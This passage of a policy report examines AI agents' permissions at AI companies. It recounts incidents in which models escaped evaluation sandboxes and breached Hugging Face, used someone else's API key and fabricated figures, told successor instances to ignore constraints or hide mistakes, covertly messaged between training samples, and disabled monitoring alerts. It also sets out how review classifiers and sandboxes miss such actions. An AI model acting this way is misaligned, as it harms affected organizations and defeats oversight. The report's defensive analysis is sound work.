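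In the institute's tests, models that were supposed to have internet access used it in much the same way as models that had it by accident, so closing accidental connections would not solve the whole problem. When a task requires the internet, a company has to restrict which sites the agent can reach and what it can send to them.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, which were running with reduced safeguards behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models got past those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally.

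The agents' task was to break into test targets, which required nothing outside the test environment. Their formal permissions were already limited to that environment, so granting fewer would have changed little. The problem was what the agents could reach after they got out. They gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials tied to several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate test on the same day, another internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to get administrator rights.

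Least privilege could still have reduced the damage if OpenAI had applied it more strictly to the systems around the agents. When a shared service has only the administrative rights its job requires, an agent that takes it over gains no others. An agent can also use leftover access that earlier agents obtained, so the company also has to cancel every credential one agent has reached before it starts the next. Short-lived credentials would do part of this automatically.

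Accounts differ on how OpenAI noticed the hack. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, writes that OpenAI didn't know about it until Hugging Face told the company weeks later. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company detected and investigated the unexpected behaviour. Both could be true if staff noticed a problem in the tests before they knew whose systems the models had entered. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, and the activity that led to the breach had begun in May.

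OpenAI says the models were trying to complete their evaluations. If so, this was the same focus on finishing the task that Anthropic saw in its own models, combined with enough skill to get past a barrier. Anthropic's models had no barrier to get past because the connection was already open. The technical limits failed in the OpenAI case, which makes it more worrying for anyone who relies on sandboxes and a better test of the claim that such limits will hold as models improve.

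### OpenAI's later disclosures

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, which it had observed over roughly six months, mostly while developing and testing its systems. In two of them, models were writing summaries so that they could continue long tasks, and they added instructions to ignore their constraints or to hide mistakes from the user. Access had little to do with these two incidents, but it mattered a good deal in others.

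IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model about earnings figures in a California county. The model searched public code repositories for exposed API keys, found one and used it without authorization. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for.

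Removing permissions from the agent's own account would not have helped here, because the key belonged to someone else. The task required reading public web pages. If the model's tool had been able to fetch pages but not attach a key to a request, the model could not have used the key. Such a tool would also block legitimate work with services that require a login, so a company would have to decide which tasks justify a tool that can attach keys.

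In another case, a user asked an unreleased model for the names of lakes larger than five square kilometres. The model found the correct answer with a short program, but its instructions called for a citation from the web, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without asking the user. The task only required permission to read the web, and an agent that couldn't upload anything would have had to report that it had no web source. The list of lakes was harmless, but an agent working on a confidential document could have published that document for the same trivial reason.

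Models in training also used an internal software repository to send messages between separate training samples. They exchanged requests and replies while searching for missing input files, which they never recovered. Read-only access would have prevented this if the models only needed to look up code, and a separate area for each sample would have prevented it if they had to save their work there. Write access to a shared place lets a model communicate with everyone who reads it, as Anthropic's incident-response agent had already shown with Slack.

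OpenAI disclosed more incidents in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the four cases involved financial, medical and government data, and that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. OpenAI also said that agents on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a system that monitors its models, according to *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

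### New access rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began tightening access in April, well before it knew about most of these incidents. It cut the number of staff and automated accounts that could reach model weights or customer data at any time. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and it now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. It also retired some old configurations and shared services. This work took priority over research where necessary, and about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy.

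Anthropic mentions automated accounts, so some programs had standing access to these sensitive systems before the change. These programs may have been ordinary software without a language model. Anthropic says it reduced the number of such accounts but doesn't say it eliminated them.

None of this protected the outside organizations, because the evaluations ran in a partner's environment, where Anthropic's network rules didn't apply. Anthropic admits that its security effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It had relied largely on one layer of defence there, the environment's configuration.

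Since July, Anthropic has moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default and can connect only to the model's own service, with the keys stored outside.
- The partner checks the configuration before every evaluation, and first has the model itself look for ways out, under close supervision.
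- Each prompt lists what is in and out of scope, and gives the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet").
- The partner confirms that the exercise has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way to do it.

The last of these may prevent many violations, although it isn't an access rule. Yang and colleagues found in their experiments that failures pushed models towards more powerful tools, and a model can only fail at an exercise that has no solution. Partners still have to carry out the practices, and the July incidents came from a partner's environment that didn't work as described.

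The changes at OpenAI that Fortune describes mainly concern detection. The company says it now examines its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions much more closely. Closer monitoring can shorten an incident, but it doesn't limit what the agent can reach. OpenAI also concludes in its technical report that controls for preventing, detecting and mitigating an attack must be robust and independent of one another. The incident supports that conclusion, since the isolation failed and the monitoring did not raise the alarm.

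### Comparing the cases

| Incident | What the agent was allowed to do | What its task needed | What it did | How it came to light | Would narrower access have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cluster | Run jobs and start agents on a sensitive cluster, without prompts | Control of its own jobs | Deleted many other jobs | The jobs were missing | Yes, if it could delete only its own jobs |
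| AWS Cost Explorer | Whatever the engineer could do | A fix to one service | Deleted the environment, according to the Financial Times | The service went down | Probably, if it couldn't delete environments |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Attack a practice target, with no written limits | A connection to that target | Entered real outside systems | Searches of old transcripts | Yes, if someone had closed the connection |
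| Hugging Face breach | Attack test targets in isolation | The test environment | Entered OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems | Accounts differ | Partly, through narrower rights for the systems around it |
| County earnings question | Search the web | Public web pages | Used someone else's API key | OpenAI disclosed it in September | Yes, if its web tool couldn't use keys |

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often agents exceed their access. OpenAI says it prioritises disclosing new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. Repeat cases of a familiar problem are therefore less likely to be disclosed than the first, even though they would matter more for estimating a rate. Visible damage is also more likely to be noticed, so deleted jobs are more likely to be reported than copied files.

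Companies can find only the incidents they look for. After Anthropic reported three incidents, a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office asked whether the company could now affirm that there were no others. The January case showed that there was at least one more. OpenAI kept quiet about an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, until researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published it. The researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

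Measured rates of harmful behavior depend on which runs are counted. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The first rate is so much lower because it averages over several models and many exercises that gave them no reason to go outside the permitted scope. The higher rates come from a situation that few agents will face in ordinary use. A company that wants a rate for its own agents would have to measure it on the tasks and permissions it gives them.

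The counts can't be used to rank developers either. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of these cases partly because they searched their records and published what they found, and a developer that has reported nothing may not have searched. But a single case is enough to correct an estimate of blast radius.

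## Can approvals and automatic review make broad access safe?

A company can check what an agent does with its permissions instead of narrowing them. But the agent keeps the permissions, so the safety of the company's systems depends on how well the check works.

### Approval by the person at the keyboard

When Claude Code launched, it asked users to approve most actions. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Users approved about 93% of prompts, rising to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

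The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users have stopped checking each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That can work when an agent drifts off course slowly, but an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds leaves the user no time to intervene.

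A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, and someone who approves them without reading approves 100%. To tell the two apart, a company has to know how often people approve requests they should refuse.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is much better evidence of fatigue than the 93% figure. But the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts.

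Independent evidence is less bleak. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took seven actions beyond its assigned task. People who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches. In a second group, a model first screened the actions and flagged all seven, but participants blocked only 53.9%. Some participants may have wanted the extra actions. For example, most people in both groups allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

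Even an attentive user can't properly judge an approval prompt that leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

Many users also turn off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that the methods companies use to reduce approval fatigue either let the agent do more unchecked or depend on a correctly configured sandbox.

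### How auto mode decides

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo, and actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
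2. A classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of sub-agents. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain planted instructions.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the action again with step-by-step reasoning.
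4. If the classifier still objects, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

The classifier applies more than 20 rules against things like destroying data, turning off logs, searching for usable credentials and changing jobs the agent didn't create. It also checks whether the user authorized the particular action. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete branches on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the local copies.

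Auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, where it has blocked some serious mistakes. In one long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. If Claude's account had lacked permission to grant that role, the second mistake would have been prevented without a classifier.

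### What the missed 17% means

Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude, to finish a task, had gone beyond what an employee authorized. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

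Out of 1,000 such attempts, auto mode would stop about 830 and let 170 through. The harm from those 170 depends on the agent's access. The table reuses the invented costs from the case for broad access, where a failure costs at most $1 million under broad access and at most $10,000 under narrow access. The last column assumes that under broad access only one failure in 100 costs the full $1 million and the rest cost $10,000 each.

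| Access and review | Attempts that get through | Cost if every failure does the most damage | Cost if one in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, no review | 1,000 | $1 billion | $19.9 million |
| Broad, auto mode | 170 | $170 million | $3.4 million |
| Narrow, no review | 1,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Narrow, auto mode | 170 | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |

If most failures are minor accidents, broad access with auto mode does less damage than narrow access with no review. If every failure is as damaging as possible, broad access with auto mode does 17 times as much damage, and auto mode would have to catch 99% of attempts to match narrow access. A hijacked agent or one working against its developer is closer to this second case. Anthropic's 83% figure doesn't measure how well auto mode handles such an agent, because the 52 actions it is based on came from a model trying to help.

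Tests with deliberate attacks give somewhat better catch rates. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks turned off, so this test provides almost no evidence of what auto mode adds.

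A company can make the review stricter where mistakes would do serious damage by relying on the quick first check alone. That check misses 6.6% of overeager actions, compared with 17% for the full process, but it also blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4%. That many wrongly blocked actions might be acceptable on a training cluster but would be very frustrating in everyday coding.

Adding human review to automatic review may not help much. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and human testers blocked only six of the 116 it missed. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful engineer would presumably do better than the average tester, and Anthropic says auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

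Auto mode is also a weak safeguard against a dishonest employee, because it mainly checks whether an action matches what the user wants. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every test call when the user's own message asked for it. Since August, Anthropic has described a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. For other actions, the company still has to decide separately whether the employee should have the access.

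### A tighter boundary with fewer prompts

A sandbox saves people from having to judge each action. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code in which commands can change files only in the working folder and connect to the internet only through a separate program that checks the destination. The operating system applies both limits to every script or program a command starts.

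Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read. Without the file limit, it could change files outside the folder and escape the sandbox.

Because these boundaries limit what the agent can reach, it can work inside them without asking, and the user gets a prompt only when it tries to go outside them. In Anthropic's own use, this cut approval prompts by 84%. At that rate, a session that would have produced 300 prompts produces about 48. Each of those concerns a step out of the sandbox, so it deserves more attention than a request to run a routine test.

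Isolation can make agents harder to monitor. Claude Cowork runs code in a sealed virtual machine that the security software on the user's computer can't inspect. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that isolates its agents may therefore learn about an attack later than it otherwise would.

Data can also leave through an approved destination. Cowork's network filter, for example, allowed an upload to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now thinks of approving an address as granting everything a program can do there. Approving a code-hosting site so that an agent can download software may also let the agent publish files on it. The company therefore has to apply least privilege to each destination by restricting the operations allowed there. The web version of Claude Code does this for code changes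 by checking that each push goes to the branch configured for that session.

Sandboxes need upkeep because someone has to configure each new tool. They are also hard to use for some of the most valuable work at an AI company. An agent that manages training runs has to send commands to a cluster outside the sandbox, where only the permissions on the agent's account limit what those commands can do.

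### Approval by a second person

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because attention is limited, asking people to approve every action can be less safe than asking them to approve a few important ones. Suppose each of 30,000 agents asks for approval 20 times a day. At ten seconds a request, reviewing them all would take about 1,700 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 200 people. If only one request in 10,000 needed a second person, there would be 60 a day, and spending ten minutes on each would take ten hours of staff time a day.

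People seem to look more carefully at less frequent, more substantial requests. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't prove that security is better, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

A second approver is also less likely than the engineer who started the task to want it finished quickly. This helps only if the approver knows what the action will do and what the agent can already access. Parkinson and colleagues note that approval decisions rarely take existing access into account. A request to contact an outside address may look harmless to someone who doesn't know that the agent has just read confidential files.

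The company also has to decide in advance which actions need a second person's approval. Deleting a database is an obvious candidate. Sending a file outside the company is easier to overlook but just as irreversible, because the recipient will still know what it said. Some of Anthropic's customers already make similar exceptions to auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks every call by hand when working on production infrastructure, and one at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. In both cases, though, the approver is the engineer who started the agent, not a second person.

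### Which checks can replace narrow permissions

A sandbox can replace narrow permissions for work that stays inside it, provided the isolation holds. It didn't hold in OpenAI's tests in July. Once the work involves a shared repository, a chat channel or a cluster, the agent's accounts on those systems also need limits.

For rare actions, a second person's approval can replace a narrow permanent permission if the server refuses the action until that person agrees. Anthropic's rule for access to model weights is meant to work this way. The agent has no usable permission before the approval, which can cover one action and then expire. If only the agent's own software asks for approval, the account still has the permission, and anything else that uses the account can skip the request.

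Prompts at every step and automatic review can supplement narrow permissions but can't replace them, because when either one fails, the agent can do whatever its account allows. Reviewing the finished code doesn't solve this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) observes that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. For example, a reviewer who reads a correct patch won't learn from it that the agent also deleted a dataset.

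But narrow permissions can't replace these checks either. In comments to NIST, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of an agent that has no access to email but passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent has permission to edit the calendar, so the server accepts the change. A person or a classifier that compares the edit with the user's request might stop it.

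## What do laws and official guidance require?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally. None limits the permissions a company may give an agent. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

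### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, and three of these bear directly on agents inside the company:

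- The company has to review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally".
- It has to secure unreleased model weights against tampering or transfer "by internal or external parties".
- It has to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

The company chooses its own approach, so it could give every agent an engineer's account as long as its framework explained how it manages the resulting risk. The law also applies only to catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. The risk that an agent deletes a month of experiments is far below that threshold.

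One of the law's main requirements is that a developer publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so the requirement doesn't cover models used only inside the company. Anthropic, for example, doesn't have to publish a transparency report on its Model 2 as long as it keeps the model internal.

For internal use, the developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The office must review reports of serious incidents, but the law does not explicitly require it to review these summaries. According to an analysis written for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from its public disclosure requirements. The amendments also cut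 the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

The state can seek that penalty when a company breaks its own framework. A company that promises in its framework that no agent will have standing access to model weights commits a violation if it grants that access. A violation would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only "appropriate controls". A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to keep precise access rules out of the framework, even if the security team follows them.

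### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the version taking effect as aligned with California's law. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects, but it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which leaves less room for a vague answer about agents.

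New York also gives its regulator more power. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must approve any reporting schedule other than quarterly, and it can write rules that require further reporting. The office probably wouldn't need a new law to ask for a summary of what internal agents can access. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a framework on the same ten subjects and to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California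 nor New York requires such audits, though a bill in the New York State Senate would add annual third-party checks.

The Illinois auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. That could be an improvement on METR's October review, which relied on Anthropic's own report. If a framework bars agents from starting large training runs without a person's approval, an auditor could ask for the cluster's account settings to verify this. The company picks and pays the auditor, but it can't make the fee depend on the result. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies.

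The auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If the framework sets no limit on agents' access, the auditor has little to test. The audit report must also contain a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls. An auditor could read that as covering agents' permissions, but the only example in the text is appointing senior staff to take charge of compliance. A yearly audit may also be too slow for this subject, because what Anthropic counts as routine access changed greatly within a year.

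### Which incidents a company has to report

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents, California within 15 days and the other two within 72 hours. The definition of these incidents leaves out much of what agents did in 2025 and 2026. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if a catastrophic risk has come about. Deception counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

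A sub-agent's deletion of jobs on Anthropic's cluster would fall well short of this. OpenAI's agents came closer when they turned off alerts in a monitoring system, but OpenAI would first have to decide whether they had deceived anyone and how much the risk had grown. Even an agent that copied model weights to an outside server might not trigger a report if it hurt nobody and did not try to hide.

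Employees may notice excess permissions long before a regulator does. California gives special protection to whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside those roles who notices that an agent can access a cluster it shouldn't would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

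### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer can show that it complies by following the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other means.

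The Code's safety and security chapter covers the use of a model as well as its sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that, under the chapter's fourth commitment, a company decides whether to proceed with the development, the market release "and/or the use of the model" based on whether the risks are acceptable. The company also decides what counts as acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

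It is less clear whether the chapter covers a model that never goes on sale. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting say its obligations apply to providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. A developer that sells one model in Europe and keeps a stronger one for its own staff could argue that the chapter doesn't cover the stronger one.

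The Code treats insider threats more concretely than the American laws do. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four measures. Companies have to check the backgrounds of people who could get read or write access to unreleased model weights, train staff to recognize insider threats, look for signs of tampering in training data, and put sandboxes around models to make self-exfiltration less likely. The last measure treats the model as a possible insider and restricts what it can reach, but it is aimed at theft of the weights and would do little about an agent that can stop every job on a cluster.

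| Law or code | Does it cover purely internal models? | Does it restrict agents' access? | Who checks? | From when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, through the framework and confidential summaries | No | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the Attorney General can sue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, in the same way | No, but the regulator can add reporting rules | A new state office and the Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
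| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, in the same way | No | Independent auditors, a state agency and the Attorney General | 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits |
| EU AI Act and Code | Unclear if the model never goes on the EU market | Partly, through sandboxes against self-exfiltration | The European Commission | Rules from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

### Guidance that names least privilege

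Official guidance is more specific than the law about what agents should be able to do, but it is not binding. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles, the first of which is least privilege. They want an agent's permissions to match its current task and change with it.

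Official guidance divides the work among developers, deployers and cloud platforms. An agent's developer should tie permissions to the task instead of to a permanent identity, and check each tool call before it runs. The deployer, the organization that uses the agent, should decide which actions need fresh authorization and limit the agent's access to the machine it runs on. Cloud platforms should supply isolated environments with restricted files and networks.

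This division assumes that different organizations can hold each other to their duties. In internal deployment, one company builds the model and the agent, uses the agent, and sometimes runs the computers too. A customer can refuse to give a vendor's agent an administrator's account, but a research team that wants one for its own agent only has to persuade its colleagues.

In the companion report, Bengio and colleagues also want companies to verify an agent's identity and credentials again whenever its underlying model changes. The state laws don't mention such changes. Anthropic's incident-response agent found its route to code changes after its model was upgraded.

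Governments have given similar advice. Singapore's guidance tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommends that organizations prohibit agents from using administrator privileges. China's recommendation is unusually strict, and an AI company whose agents manage training clusters might find it hard to follow. Bengio and colleagues consider least privilege a baseline requirement for security but acknowledge that it is "not yet an enforceable regulation". They call their findings exploratory, and much of their evidence about industry practice comes from the developers' own documents.

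In the United States, NIST's work on agents is still at an early stage, and its draft concept paper on agents' identities sets no rules. Bengio and colleagues report that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation have also suggested different levels of trust for agents' use of tools, and that they started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026.

Even voluntary standards could acquire some legal force. All three state laws require a company to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice into its framework. If NIST published a standard on agents' permissions, a large developer would have to address it publicly, though it could explain why it had chosen to do something else.

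### What the companies have promised

The developers' frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the state laws now hold companies to whatever those frameworks contain. Promises made outside the frameworks may not be as binding. Anthropic expects that, without further safeguards, Opus 4.6 won't get higher security permissions than a single employee. This is one of the few public statements by a developer about how much access is too much, but it covers only one model and appears in a risk report rather than a framework.

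A company can also loosen its framework without anyone's permission, though California's SB 53 requires it to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. When Anthropic stopped claiming protection against all sophisticated insiders in May 2025, it was free to do so, and SB 53 would still allow the change if the company gave its reasons.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An auditor could examine agents' permissions as part of those controls. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company could refuse to show its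 permissions or ignore the auditor's advice without breaking the law.

### A standard report on internal use

Regulators may learn very little from three confidential summaries written to three loose specifications. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single format that would serve California, New York and the EU. A developer would write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It would have to argue that this use is safe, describe its safeguards and report a set of risk indicators.

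Under a quarterly schedule, a model could go from first internal use to public announcement between two summaries. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A report tied to a model's first use would reach the regulator while the company could still narrow the model's access.

The obvious objection to these reports is that a list of which agents can reach the weights, and which of them go unmonitored, would be very useful to a thief. California's legislators accepted a version of this argument when they made the summaries confidential, and the law requires the state to restrict who may read them. Maheshwari and colleagues also intend their indicators on insider threats mainly for regulators. But each regulator that receives the report gives thieves another place to steal it from. Many of the company's own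 agents also read internal documents, and a report on gaps in monitoring could help a model avoid being monitored.

Developers can also object that the details would reveal trade secrets, such as how they organize automated research. A report could meet much of this concern by giving numbers and categories instead of system names, such as how many agents can start jobs on a training cluster without a person's approval and whether any can read model weights. Regulators would learn more than SB 53 now requires companies to disclose, and the figures would be of little use to a thief.

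Outside researchers can't challenge a confidential report, so the regulator has to judge the company's argument alone. To do that, it needs staff who understand how an agent can combine permissions or obtain new ones. Even a better report would leave the decision about access with the company. A regulator in California could read that 1,000 agents have administrator accounts and think this reckless, but SB 53 doesn't cap the number.
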